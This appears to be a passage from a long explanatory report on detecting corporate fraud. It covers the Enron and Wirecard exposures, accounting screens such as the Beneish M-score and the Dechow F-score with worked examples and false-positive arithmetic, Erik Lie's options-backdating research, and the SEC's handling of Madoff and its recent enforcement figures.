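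The newspaper was first, but it is less clear that its article caused what followed. Weil wrote about forecast profits, whereas losses hidden through the partnerships brought Enron down. But his article led Chanos to the filings, and Chanos led McLean to the story. Their doubts may have helped push down the share price, which would have weakened the Raptors directly. Enron's shares also fell because technology stocks crashed, energy prices dropped and Skilling left, so the Raptors might have run short of money even if Chanos had never seen the article.

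The memos mattered more as evidence of what Lay had been told. Watkins herself believed that Skilling and Fastow had deceived him. A jury convicted Lay of fraud in 2006, but a judge vacated the conviction because Lay died before he could appeal.

### Wirecard's critics before 2019

Wirecard, based near Munich, processed card payments for shops and websites. In 2008 the German shareholder association SdK alleged irregularities in its accounts. Lothar Binding, a member of the German parliament, writes in *Wirecard Newsletter 1* (2020) that a court later convicted two SdK managers, which made Wirecard look like the victim. The men had bet against the shares without properly disclosing it. Their convictions did not show that the accounts were sound, but later critics had to overcome the suspicion that they too were secretly betting against the shares.

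The Australian short seller John Hempton pointed Dan McCrum, a Financial Times journalist, to Wirecard in 2014. The following April McCrum began a series called "House of Wirecard" on the newspaper's Alphaville blog. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national securities regulators, later reviewed how Wirecard had been supervised, and its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) describes the main allegations. In November 2015, for example, the blog questioned why Wirecard was paying about €340 million for a group of Indian businesses whose main assets had been valued at €46 million a year earlier.

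In 2018 McCrum also reported in his series that a Mauritius fund had bought the most important of these businesses for $37 million six weeks before selling it to Wirecard as part of a $326 million package. Outsiders could not tell who owned the fund. The newspaper suspected that Wirecard was overpaying and getting the money back disguised as sales.

In February 2016 the short sellers Fraser Perring and Matthew Earl anonymously published a long attack on Wirecard through a firm called Zatarra Research and Investigations. They accused the company of money laundering and aiding illegal internet gambling, based mostly on events between 2006 and 2010. The Financial Times reported the allegations, and the shares fell sharply. The report gave readers reasons to distrust Wirecard's managers, but it was weak evidence that the company's current profits were false.

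### Pav Gill's documents and the 2019 articles

Pav Gill was Wirecard's head of legal affairs in Asia. In 2018 a colleague in Singapore told him that finance staff were forging contracts, and he brought in the law firm Rajah & Tann to investigate. Wirecard pushed him out that autumn, but he kept copies of the documents. His mother contacted journalists, and the files reached McCrum.

On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times published its first article based on the files. The law firm's preliminary report referred to "serious offences of forgery and/or of falsification of accounts", and the files showed $37 million moving in and out of Wirecard subsidiaries through outside companies. The evidence was much stronger than an analyst's doubts about a balance sheet, but it concerned a small part of the business. In March Wirecard announced that Rajah & Tann had finished its work and that the errors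 affected its 2017 revenue by €1.5 million, about 0.1% of the total.

The newspaper next examined the partner companies that processed payments in countries where Wirecard had no licence. Wirecard recorded the fees from these payments as its own revenue. Internal documents showed that three such partners supplied 95% of its operating profit before depreciation in 2016. Reporters looked for the partners' offices in Dubai and the Philippines and found that they were tiny or did not exist. The day after the newspaper published the 95% figure in April, Wirecard released its 2018 accounts with a clean opinion from its auditor, EY.

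On 15 October 2019 the Financial Times published internal spreadsheets listing 34 customers whose payments had supposedly gone through the Dubai partner, Al Alam. Eight had closed down before the date of the business attributed to them, and another 15 told reporters they had never heard of Al Alam. Readers could now telephone the customers themselves instead of having to trust Gill, the reporters or any short seller.

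### Why BaFin suspected the accusers

Two bodies supervised Wirecard's accounts. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private organisation with about 15 staff, examined listed companies' accounts. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, could ask FREP to examine a company but could take over only under certain conditions, such as substantial doubts about FREP's handling of the examination. BaFin also policed share trading, where it could act alone. ESMA's chronology shows how the two bodies responded to each round of allegations.

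| Date | New allegation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Zatarra report | In March BaFin began investigating investors who had bet against Wirecard |
| September 2016 | A whistleblower tells FREP of balances missing from subsidiaries' accounts | In December FREP finished examining the 2014 accounts and found no sign of error |
| February 2017 | Manager Magazin questions the accounts | BaFin asked whether this changed FREP's view, and FREP said it did not |
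| 30 January 2019 | Forged contracts in Singapore | BaFin opened a market manipulation inquiry on 1 February, asked FREP to examine the half-year accounts on 15 February, and banned new short positions on 18 February |
| 29 March 2019 | Doubts that the partners' business is real | On 10 April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two journalists and a number of traders |
| 15 October 2019 | The Al Alam customer list | FREP widened its examination but waited for the results of a special audit |

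BaFin had some reason to be suspicious. It knew about the 2008 case, and the Zatarra report of 2016 was anonymous and came from a firm with no record of publishing research. BaFin's job included investigating whether the people behind the report had manipulated the share price. Raimund Röseler, who ran its banking supervision, told the parliamentary inquiry that staff had analysed the report, according to the Bundestag's *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 19/36* (2021).

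Short selling of Wirecard shares rose quickly in early 2019. *Germany's Bafin bans Wirecard short positions, cites negative reports* reports that the proportion of the company's shares out on loan, a rough measure of short interest, rose from 3.5% at the start of February to 12.8% about two weeks later. BaFin argued that this was making the shares' value uncertain. On Friday 15 February, Munich prosecutors also sent BaFin a fax about an alleged extortion attempt. According to SdK's (2021) summary of the hearings, the prosecutors wrote that the news agency Bloomberg was demanding €6 million from Wirecard and threatening negative coverage if it did not pay.

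The following Monday, BaFin's *Wirecard AG* (2019) announced that investors could not open or increase net short positions until 18 April, though they could keep existing ones. Simmons & Simmons' *BaFin publishes short selling ban in Wirecard AG* (2019) notes that BaFin had never used this power before under the EU's short-selling rules. Nikolova's *ESMA agrees with German regulator to introduce short selling ban* (2019) reports that ESMA accepted that there was a serious threat to market confidence and called the ban proportionate. ESMA's later review covered financial reporting and did not reassess the ban.

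The evidence behind the ban was weak. The extortion story came from Wirecard's side. Landgraf's *Finanzpolitischer Patriotismus* describes how the company's lawyer had taken claims about Bloomberg and the Financial Times to the prosecutors. The jump in short selling could have been part of a plot, but it would also have happened if investors had read the newspaper and believed it. Banning new short positions in Wirecard did not help establish whether the contracts were forged.

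The division of powers explains part of BaFin's behaviour. BaFin could stop short sellers over a weekend, but the examination it requested from FREP on the same Friday produced no result until July 2020, after Wirecard was insolvent. ESMA also found that BaFin's accounting team sometimes did not know about relevant press articles, even ones that had caused a large fall in the share price. BaFin could therefore treat such articles as a trading problem without questioning the accounts. Some members of BaFin's market abuse team had traded Wirecard securities, which ESMA considered a possible conflict of interest.

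BaFin filed a criminal complaint against journalists in April 2019 but none against Wirecard until June 2020, and the legal structure does not explain the difference. BaFin pointed to the prosecutors. In the Bundestag's *Endgültiges Protokoll (Bandabschrift) 19/28* (2021), one witness recalled being told that the prosecutors had favoured a short-selling ban over a halt in trading. SdK reports that members of the inquiry thought BaFin was trying to shift the blame for its own misjudgement, although SdK had its own history with the case.

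BloombergQuint's *German Siege Mentality Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal* quotes lawmakers who blamed the failures on hostility to foreigners, political cronyism and a longing for "a digital national champion". Wirecard had entered the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in September 2018, and many of its critics were British. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, and the inquiry took place in an election year, when opposition parties had an interest in criticising the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, a candidate for chancellor. Prosecutors eventually dropped the cases against the Financial Times journalists.

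### The missing €1.9 billion

Six days after the Al Alam article, Wirecard hired KPMG to investigate the allegations. Wirecard said that trustees were holding large sums as security for the partner business. To check this, KPMG asked for bank statements covering a balance of €1 billion, but Wirecard could not produce them. KPMG's report came out on 28 April 2020, and Wirecard told investors that it contained no incriminating evidence. This was misleading, because KPMG had been unable to confirm that the money existed. BaFin began investigating the company's statements the next day and filed a criminal complaint on 2 June.

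On 16 June EY told Wirecard that the banks supposedly holding €1.9 billion of its money had said the confirmations were forged. Wirecard admitted on 22 June that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency three days later. The missing sum was larger than the total net profit Wirecard had reported from 2010 to 2018, about €1.4 billion. EY discovered the forgeries very late, having approved the previous year's accounts while the Financial Times was already questioning the partners' business.

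Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other defendants went on trial in Munich in December 2022. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reports that Braun says he was deceived by Jan Marsalek, the former chief operating officer, who is still on the run. In September 2026 the judges rejected Braun's claim to be a victim, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). The verdict is due on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). Moechel's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (2026) puts the damage at about €24 billion and notes that Braun had spent five and a half years in custody by June 2026.

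### Where the two cases agree

In both cases short sellers were suspicious early and passed their suspicions to a reporter, but neither Chanos nor the Zatarra report had identified the central fraud. Chanos saw a company that earned too little and had partnerships he couldn't understand. The Zatarra report concentrated on money laundering from years earlier. The short sellers were right to distrust the companies, but a regulator could not have brought an accounting case on what they knew.

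Watkins and Gill had much better evidence. Both first tried to get their companies to investigate. Watkins's memos stayed inside Enron for almost five months, and the company was bankrupt by the time the public read them. Gill's documents reached a newspaper that could publish them and keep investigating, and its articles appeared 17 months before Wirecard admitted that the money was probably missing. If Gill had complained only to Braun, the documents might have had as little effect as Watkins's memos.

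Inside documents therefore played a larger part at Wirecard than at Enron, where the Journal obtained its partnership document only after the company had announced the losses. But they did not convince BaFin or many investors, who continued to believe Wirecard throughout 2019. The articles created enough pressure for a special audit, and the fraud became undeniable when accountants asked for bank records that Wirecard could not supply.

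Who counts as the first to detect the fraud at Wirecard depends on when its exposure began. Under the rules that Dyck and colleagues used, the credit would go to employees if it began with the 2019 articles, which relied on a whistleblower. If it began with the 2015 series, the credit would probably go to the media or, because of Hempton's tip, to short sellers.

Two cases can show how short sellers, insiders and reporters make up for one another's weaknesses, but not how often they do. Enron and Wirecard are famous partly because outsiders correctly warned about them. Investors also attack companies that turn out to be honest, and those cases soon drop out of the news. Other investors may have been right about a fraud but never found an insider like Gill to supply the documents. WorldCom's even larger fraud came out without a newspaper investigation or a short seller's report.

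## Detecting false accounts from public data

Chanos and his staff read Enron's footnotes repeatedly, which is slow and only helps if someone has already decided to examine the company. Accounting researchers have looked for calculations that anyone can run on every listed company at once, using only the figures companies must publish.

### Why invented profit leaves a trace

What a company owns must equal what it owes plus what belongs to its shareholders. Profit adds to the shareholders' part, so a company that invents $20 million of profit must also show $20 million more in assets or less in debts. An auditor can check a bank balance with the bank, so it is easier to claim that customers have yet to pay, which adds to the company's *receivables*. The company could also overstate its stock of unsold goods or, like WorldCom, record everyday costs as equipment.

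Nobody will ever pay an invented bill, so the company must either write off the false asset, which reduces profit, or keep it on the books. If it keeps the asset, it has to invent another $20 million of sales to report the same total the next year, and its false receivables grow to $40 million.

In *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (2011), Dechow, Ge and colleagues looked for signs of false accounting using 2,190 SEC enforcement releases from 1982 to 2005, which identified 676 companies with misstated accounts. When these companies overstated their profits, their accruals (profit not yet received in cash) were unusually high compared with other companies'. They also had an unusually high share of "soft" assets, meaning everything except cash and property, plant and equipment. Soft assets are easier to inflate because their value depends more on managers' assumptions.

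Accruals were already about as high in the years before the misstatement as during it. Managers may have used up the legal ways of inflating profits before they turned to illegal ones. Or they may have expanded too fast and started to manipulate the accounts when the expected growth did not come.

### The M-score

Beneish (1999), in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*, compared several dozen known manipulators with 2,332 other companies and combined eight ratios into one number, the M-score:

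M = 4.679 TATA + 0.920 DSRI + 0.892 SGI + 0.528 GMI + 0.404 AQI − 0.327 LVGI − 0.172 SGAI + 0.115 DEPI − 4.84

Some of the ratios pick up distortions that manipulation causes, such as inflated receivables, and others pick up conditions that might tempt managers to manipulate, such as a falling profit margin.

Suppose a pump maker's sales grow from $100 million to $110 million. At the end of the year, its managers invent another $20 million of sales on credit. The table shows the company's figures in millions of dollars, ignoring tax on the invented profit.

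| Item | Last year | This year, true | This year, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Cost of goods sold | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| Selling, general and administrative costs | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Depreciation | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Profit from continuing operations | 9 | 10 | 30 |
| Cash from operations | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Receivables | 15 | 16.5 | 36.5 |
| All current assets, including receivables | 40 | 44 | 64 |
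| Property, plant and equipment | 45 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Total assets | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Current liabilities and long-term debt | 40 | 44 | 44 |

Seven of the ratios compare this year with last year, so a value of 1 means no change.

| Ratio | Calculation | True | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSRI, receivables | Receivables ÷ sales, this year over last | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| GMI, gross margin | (Sales − cost of goods) ÷ sales, last year over this | 1.00 | 0.81 |
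| AQI, asset quality | Share of assets that are neither current assets nor property, plant and equipment, this year over last | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| SGI, sales growth | Sales, this year over last | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| DEPI, depreciation | Depreciation ÷ (depreciation + property, plant and equipment), last year over this | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SGAI, overheads | Selling, general and administrative costs ÷ sales, this year over last | 1.00 | 0.85 |
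| LVGI, leverage | (Current liabilities + long-term debt) ÷ total assets, this year over last | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| TATA, accruals | (Profit − cash from operations) ÷ total assets | −0.018 | 0.138 |
| **M-score** | | **−2.48** | **−0.85** |

A score above the usual threshold of −1.78 marks a company as a likely manipulator. Falsifying the accounts raises the score from well below this threshold to above it. Nearly all of the increase comes from the receivables ratio, which adds 0.80, and the accruals ratio, which adds 0.73. The invented sales also improve the gross margin, which lowers the score slightly.

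The label "likely manipulator" overstates the probability, though. The M-score comes from a probit model, which uses the normal curve to convert a score into a probability. The threshold score of −1.78 corresponds to only about a 4% probability of manipulation, and the pump maker's −0.85 to about 20%. Beneish set the threshold low because missing a fraud usually costs an investor much more than wrongly suspecting an honest company.

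An honest company can easily cross the cutoff. If sales grow by 60%, receivables rise by 40% relative to sales because new customers get longer to pay, accruals reach 5% of assets, and nothing else changes, the score is about −1.34. The formula can also miss a fraud like WorldCom's. When a company records running costs as equipment, its reported profit and cash from operations rise by the same amount, because the payments now count as investment. The two increases cancel out in the accruals ratio, and receivables don't change.

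### Cornell students and Enron

In 1998 students in a Cornell University course applied Beneish's model, not yet published in its final form, to Enron's accounts. They concluded that Enron might be manipulating its earnings and recommended selling the shares. This was more than two years before the newspaper article that led Chanos to Enron.

The students' report did not expose Enron. They had a statistical warning but could not point to a particular false entry. The shares kept rising until 2000, so a short seller who followed their advice would have lost a lot of money before they fell.

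Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, may have had the same warning. Beneish, who consulted for the firm, told Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, where he teaches, that his model flagged Enron for Andersen "before the debacle". He also said that the accounting firms' lawyers did not want auditors to use such models because they feared lawsuits over wrongly flagged companies.

One famous success doesn't show how well the model works in general. According to a summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory, the model flagged 12 of the 17 most prominent frauds of 1998 to 2002 in advance, while flagging 14.5% of all companies. That is a good record, but prominent frauds tend to be large and may be easier to detect.

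### The F-score

Dechow and colleagues built a second test, the F-score, from their much larger set of SEC cases. The score is the estimated probability that a company has misstated its accounts, divided by the average probability for all companies. A score of 1.4 therefore means a risk 40% above average. The simplest version uses accruals, receivables, inventory, soft assets and a few measures of performance, all from the main financial statements. Later versions add other public information, such as the number of employees and the share price.

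Manipulators' cash sales were rising, though the researchers had expected them to be weak. Many of these companies may really have been growing, or may have pushed goods onto customers at the end of a quarter. Manipulators also tended to cut staff relative to their assets. A company can invent assets more easily than workers, so the gap may be a sign that the assets are false. Simple accruals identified manipulators better than the usual estimates of "discretionary" accruals, which Fang and colleagues used in their study of short selling.

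The F-score uses a broader measure of accruals than the M-score, one that includes long-term assets, so it is more likely to catch costs falsely recorded as equipment. More than half of the misstating companies scored 1.4 or higher, but so did 20% of all public companies.

### Most flagged companies are honest

A test that flags one company in five gives a regulator a very long list, and other studies found even higher rates. *Using Beneish model to detect corporate financial statement fraud in Greece* reports that 8,486 of 25,468 Greek companies, or 33%, had M-scores above −2.2 in 2011 and 2012. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, calculated both scores for large American companies from 1998 to 2000. Among those that Andersen did not audit, 62% exceeded −2.2 on the M-score and 41% exceeded 1.4 on the F-score. Andersen's clients did slightly better on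 both tests.

The 62% figure probably overstates the problem. A threshold of −2.2 is much easier to cross than −1.78, and the researchers combined three years into one observation per company, so a company may count as flagged even if it crossed the threshold only once. Their appendix also gives the weight on overheads as +0.172, whereas Beneish's is −0.172. This may be only a misprint, but if they used the printed formula, a company with no accruals and no change in any ratio would score −2.14 instead of −2.48, which is high enough to be flagged.

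Because fraud is rare, even a much better test would mostly flag honest companies (*false positives*). In an example from the Kelley School of Business, based on newer prediction models, 60 of 10,000 listed companies are fraudulent. The models catch 70% of the frauds but also flag 40% of the honest companies.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 3,976 | 4,018 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 5,964 | 5,982 |
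| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The probability that a flagged company is fraudulent is 42 ÷ 4,018, or about 1%. Before the test it was 0.6%. In general, if *p* is the share of companies that are fraudulent, *h* the share of frauds that the test flags and *f* the share of honest companies that it flags, the probability is

*hp* ÷ (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The answer depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows. Sixty in 10,000 is roughly the rate at which the authorities catch companies. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large companies commit securities fraud in a given year. With *p* at 10% and the same test, the probability rises to 16%. Some of the 3,976 "honest" companies would then be uncaught frauds. This calculation assumes the test detects uncaught frauds as reliably as caught ones. It may not, because researchers built the models on cases the SEC had pursued, and the SEC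 prefers cases with strong evidence.

Whether 1% or 16% is good enough depends on what the user does next. An auditor who fully investigates every flagged company will waste most of the effort. An investor can avoid the shares, which costs little if the company turns out to be honest. *Earnings Manipulation and Expected Returns* (Beneish, Lee and Nichols, 2013) found that companies with high M-scores later earned lower returns, even compared with others of similar size or with similar short interest. The score may partly be measuring poor business prospects here, but an investor would want to avoid those too.

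Beneish and Patrick Vorst later compared seven models by weighing the cost of missed frauds against the cost of false positives. The newer models caught nearly twice as many frauds as the M-score but flagged so many more honest companies that the M-score was still the best value for investors. Beneish created the M-score, so he has an obvious interest in that result. But the cost of false positives also matters for any new model that its developers promote by its hit rate alone, since a model that flagged every company would have a hit rate of 100%. For example, McCombs School of Business' *To Catch Financial Rats, a Better Mousetrap* reports that a score called EQSCORE identified 71% of the company-years that the SEC later investigated, compared with 55% for the next-best model.

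### First digits, machine learning and language models

Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen (2015), in *Financial Statement Errors*, compared the first digits of the figures in companies' financial statements with Benford's law. Under this law, which many collections of numbers follow, the first digit is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. For each company, they averaged the gap between the actual and expected frequencies over the nine digits. When companies restated their accounts, the corrected versions followed the law more closely than the false ones. Larger gaps also helped to predict which companies the SEC would accuse of misstatements.

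The digit test needs no data from earlier years or other companies. But one set of accounts contains few numbers. Even when 100 honest figures come from a distribution that follows Benford's law exactly, chance alone produces an average gap of about 2.3 percentage points between each digit's actual and expected share, which can easily hide a few false entries. A company that inflated every figure by the same percentage would also tend to pass, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant leaves the pattern intact.

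In *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms Using a Machine Learning Approach*, Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020) trained an algorithm on earlier years to find its own combinations of 28 financial statement items, then tested it on 2003 to 2008. It ranked a random fraudulent company-year as more suspicious than a random non-fraudulent one 72.5% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a model based on Dechow and colleagues' ratios and 50% for guessing.

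Stephen Walker, another accounting researcher, disputed the test. Some frauds lasted several years and appeared in both the training data and the test data. A company's accounts look similar from one year to the next, so the algorithm could score well by recognising companies from the training data. Bao and colleagues had a rule to prevent this, but Walker showed that they had applied it inconsistently and that the algorithm's advantage shrank when he corrected the data. Bao and colleagues defended their main conclusion, and the journal published a correction in 2022. Even by the original figures, the algorithm would have wrongly flagged many honest companies.

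Language models can use the text of an annual report as well as its numbers. Bhattacharya and Mickovic (2024), in *Accounting Fraud Detection Using Contextual Language Learning*, trained the language model BERT on the section in which managers discuss their results. For the same number of companies investigated, it found three times as many fraudulent company-years as an earlier model based on numbers. The large general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 can process a whole report, but they are harder to test on old frauds. Their training text includes years of news about Enron, so a model may flag Enron's 2000 report because of that news rather than anything in the report. A fair test would use reports published after the model's training ended, and researchers would have to wait years for any frauds to come out.

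### How Erik Lie found backdated options

Lie's 2005 study, which led to The Wall Street Journal's prize-winning stories, avoided much of the false-positive problem because he looked for a pattern across thousands of decisions rather than judging each company from a single year.

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a company's shares fall to $20 on 3 March and recover to $30 by the end of the month, when the board grants its chief executive 100,000 options. If the company dates the grant 3 March instead, he can buy the shares for $1 million less. This is called *backdating*, and it can be legal if the company discloses it and accounts for it correctly. But companies that backdated in secret told shareholders that they had granted the options at the market price, and left an expense out of their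 accounts.

Researchers already knew that share prices tended to rise after option grants. The usual explanation was that boards granted options just before they announced good news. Lie looked at almost 6,000 grants to chief executives between 1992 and 2002 and found that prices also fell before the grants, so the grant dates tended to coincide with a low in the share price.

Lie then separated the part of each price movement that came from the whole stock market. That part also tended to fall before the grants and rise after them. An executive may know that his own company is about to report good profits, but he can't know that the whole market is about to go up. Lie concluded that at least some companies must have chosen the grant dates afterwards.

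A rule change on 29 August 2002 provided a further test. Companies now had to report grants to executives within two business days, which left little time to look back for a better date. In *Does Backdating Explain the Stock Price Pattern around Executive Stock Option Grants?*, Heron and Lie (2007) found that the stock price pattern around grants became much weaker after the change. It disappeared for grants that companies reported within a day and persisted for those they reported late. If good luck or inside knowledge had caused the pattern, it would not have depended on how quickly companies reported the grants.

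Lie's averages showed that backdating was common but not who had done it. The Journal's reporters examined individual executives' grants. If a month has 21 trading days, a randomly dated grant has a 1 in 21 chance of falling on the day with the lowest price. The chance that six grants in a row do so is 1 in 21⁶, or about 1 in 86 million. Even among thousands of executives, luck would hardly ever produce such a record, so it is much stronger evidence than a high M-score.

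The authorities investigated more than 100 companies, many of which restated their accounts. William McGuire, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealth, lost his job and agreed in 2007 to a settlement worth $468 million. Heron and Lie later estimated that 29% of companies manipulated stock option grants to top executives at some point between 1996 and 2005. Investigators still needed e-mails and board records to prove individual cases, but they now knew which documents to ask for.

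### What the tests need, and how companies can evade them

All of these methods rely on a record that companies must publish in a standard form. Lie could compare thousands of grants because every listed company had to disclose the date and price of each one, and anyone could look up the share price on those dates. The M-score requires two years of accounts in which "receivables" means the same thing at every company. Outsiders could not have calculated one for Theranos, which published no accounts. Where no such record exists, outsiders need another source of figures or have to measure the product themselves. Harry Markopolos analysed the suspiciously steady returns of Bernard Madoff's investment business, and researchers tested Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road.

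Dishonest managers can also learn from the published formulas what to avoid. A company can sell its receivables to a bank just before the end of the year, or record false profits under items the formula leaves out. Wirecard claimed to hold €1.9 billion in cash, so a test for profit without matching cash would have been less likely to detect its fraud. But manipulating one ratio can make another look worse, and a company that reports false cash risks exposure if someone checks with the bank.

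Some evidence suggests that companies have not made the M-score useless, even long after Beneish published the formula. The score flagged the Chinese drug company Kangmei in 2017, during a fraud that lasted from 2016 to 2018. Beneish and colleagues also found that it predicted returns best among companies with low accruals, whose profits looked sound by the most familiar test.

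## Regulators and inspectors

A regulator can demand figures that a company doesn't publish, whereas accounting formulas can use only the published ones. The SEC can order a company to hand over documents and can question its managers under oath. Federal inspectors visited Theranos unannounced and read the laboratory's quality-control records. Journalists and short sellers have no such powers, and most employees see only their own part of the business.

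These powers help only after an agency has decided which company to examine, and many of the SEC's inquiries produce no case. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) notes that the agency disclosed for the first time how many matters it had closed without action, 1,095 in the year to September 2025. It filed 303 standalone cases in the same period, so it dropped between three and four matters for each new case. Many of the people it investigated had presumably done nothing wrong, but establishing that still took staff time.

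### Information from routine supervision

Dyck and colleagues credited industry regulators and other agencies with 13% of the frauds that outsiders or employees exposed, and the SEC with only 7%. They think industry regulators do better because these agencies routinely collect relevant information. An aviation inspector reads maintenance complaints whether or not anyone suspects fraud. At Schein Pharmaceutical, a regulator came across the problem while using its powers for a purpose unrelated to the company's finances. The SEC relies much more on what companies choose to write in their filings, and Dyck and colleagues compare its task to looking for a needle in a haystack.

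The explanation is plausible, but the percentages represent only 20 and 10 cases. If the two groups were equally good at exposing fraud, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The 20 cases are also spread across many agencies, while the 10 all belong to the SEC.

### Why Madoff's returns were impossible

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known share-dealing firm in New York and, more discreetly, managed money for investors. The investment business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with new investors' money instead of profits. He confessed in December 2008.

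Harry Markopolos, who managed options portfolios for a competitor, began to study Madoff's results in late 1999 because his employer wanted to offer the same strategy. Madoff said he bought 30 to 35 stocks that together followed the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. He said he also bought put options, which pay out when the index falls, and sold call options, which bring in income but give away any gains above a set level. A portfolio like this should lose less than the market in bad months and gain less in good ones, but still tend to move with it.

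Madoff's reported returns hardly moved with the stock market. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), given to a committee of the House of Representatives, Markopolos said he would have expected a correlation with the S&P 500 of between 30% and 60%, but he found 6%. Madoff reported a loss in only 3 of 87 months, while the index fell in 28 of them. If the options in his stated strategy had halved the chance of a monthly loss, from 28 in 87 to 14 in 87, and the months were independent, a manager would have three or fewer losing months in only about one of every 5,000 such 87-month periods.

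In less than half an hour, Markopolos looked up how many S&P 100 options existed on the Chicago exchange and found too few for the amount of money Madoff seemed to manage. Luck might explain one fund's returns among thousands, but it could not explain this shortage. Madoff could in theory have bought options privately. Employees of another investment firm, who were worried about their own money, had considered this in internal e-mails and concluded that nobody could have taken the other side of such large trades. SEC examiners found those e-mails in April 2004.

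In 2000, Markopolos had two explanations for Madoff's returns. Either they were fictitious, or Madoff was front-running, which means trading for himself just before carrying out his customers' large orders. Front-running is illegal, but the profits would have been real. Markopolos dropped the front-running explanation later, when he learned how much money Madoff managed, because the customers would have noticed trading on that scale.

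He took an eight-page analysis to the SEC's Boston office in May 2000 and submitted a longer version in 2001. In October 2005 he submitted a third version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", in which he listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

### The check that the SEC did not make

After Madoff confessed, the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated the agency's earlier handling of him. Kotz's staff searched about 3.7 million e-mails and questioned 122 people. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), he told the Senate that the SEC had received six substantive complaints since 1992, counting Markopolos's submissions as one, and knew of two sceptical articles from 2001. The agency had carried out two investigations and three examinations. During these, staff never verified with an independent third party that Madoff was trading,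 although they came close several times.

| Inquiry | Possible check | What SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Share records of the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps central records of brokers' holdings | Got the records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| First examination, 2004–2005 | Trading data from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' own regulatory body | Drafted a letter but did not send it, because the data would take too long to review |
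| Second examination, 2004–2005 | Records of the institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Asked for them, learned that there had been no activity, and did not follow up |
| Investigation opened in 2006 | NASD records of his options on a certain date | Asked, learned that he had none, and did not follow up |
| Investigation opened in 2006 | Confirmation from the European firms he said he traded with | Drafted a letter but did not send it |

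Different offices ran the 2004 and 2005 examinations, and neither knew about the other until Madoff mentioned it to one of the teams. Both concentrated on front-running. The suspicion was reasonable, since Markopolos had once shared it, but front-running requires real trades, so outside records would have tested that theory too. Madoff expected investigators to check such records. When he gave them his DTC account number in 2006, he assumed they would call DTC the following Monday. "I thought it was the end, game over," he later told Kotz's office, according to the ABA Journal.

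The SEC missed the fraud because its staff failed to recognise what they already had, not because they lacked access to the records, which they could have obtained with a letter. Kotz describes the staff as relatively inexperienced and says they accepted implausible answers from Madoff. He found no evidence that personal or financial ties to the Madoff family had influenced their work. Markopolos had recognised the fraud and tried for years to report it, but he could not convince anyone with the power to act. Ed Manion, an SEC employee in Boston, believed him but could not persuade the agency's lawyers.

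Checking trades with outside parties would have taken little work, so the agency had a weak excuse for not doing it, even though an agency that receives thousands of complaints can't investigate each one for months and the right complaint is easier to pick out in hindsight. Kotz planned to recommend that examiners verify a sample of trades this way whenever someone makes a specific allegation of fraud.

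The examinations also did some harm. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his business, and Kotz found that this reassured them. Several private firms with no legal powers looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest.

### Distance and falling case numbers

Between 1991 and 2001, the number of cases that the SEC's enforcement division opened rose by 65%, while its staff grew by only 27%. Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, tested whether companies take advantage of the SEC's limited resources. They studied 331 companies that had to restate their profits downwards between 1997 and mid-2002, and compared their locations with those of about 11,400 other companies.

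Counties more than 100 kilometres from the SEC's headquarters or one of its five regional offices were three and a half times as likely as closer counties to have such a restatement. Among the companies that restated, the SEC was more likely to pursue those near its offices and those with more press coverage. Officials had told government auditors that travel was a significant cost. Managers near an office may also have a better idea of what the SEC will tolerate, because they meet its staff or hire people who used to work there.

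Restatements were less common near the SEC's offices, which suggests that a nearby regulator deters some companies from false reporting. If proximity only helped the SEC find misconduct, restatements should have been more common there. But the three states with the largest excess of restatements, California, Massachusetts and Washington, all have many technology companies, so it is hard to separate the effect of distance from the effect of industry.

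The SEC has recently brought far fewer enforcement actions. It brought between 583 and 862 a year from fiscal 2018 to 2024, then 456 in 2025 (Huffman, Jindra and Johannesson, *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory*, 2026). In fiscal 2026 it brought 348, with about $1.1 billion in penalties and other payments (WilmerHale, *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One*, 2026). Actions against public companies fell by 71% in fiscal 2026 (Randall, *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, 2026). The SEC started only ten new accounting and auditing cases in 2025, a fifth of the average for the previous eight years (Cornerstone Research, *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*).

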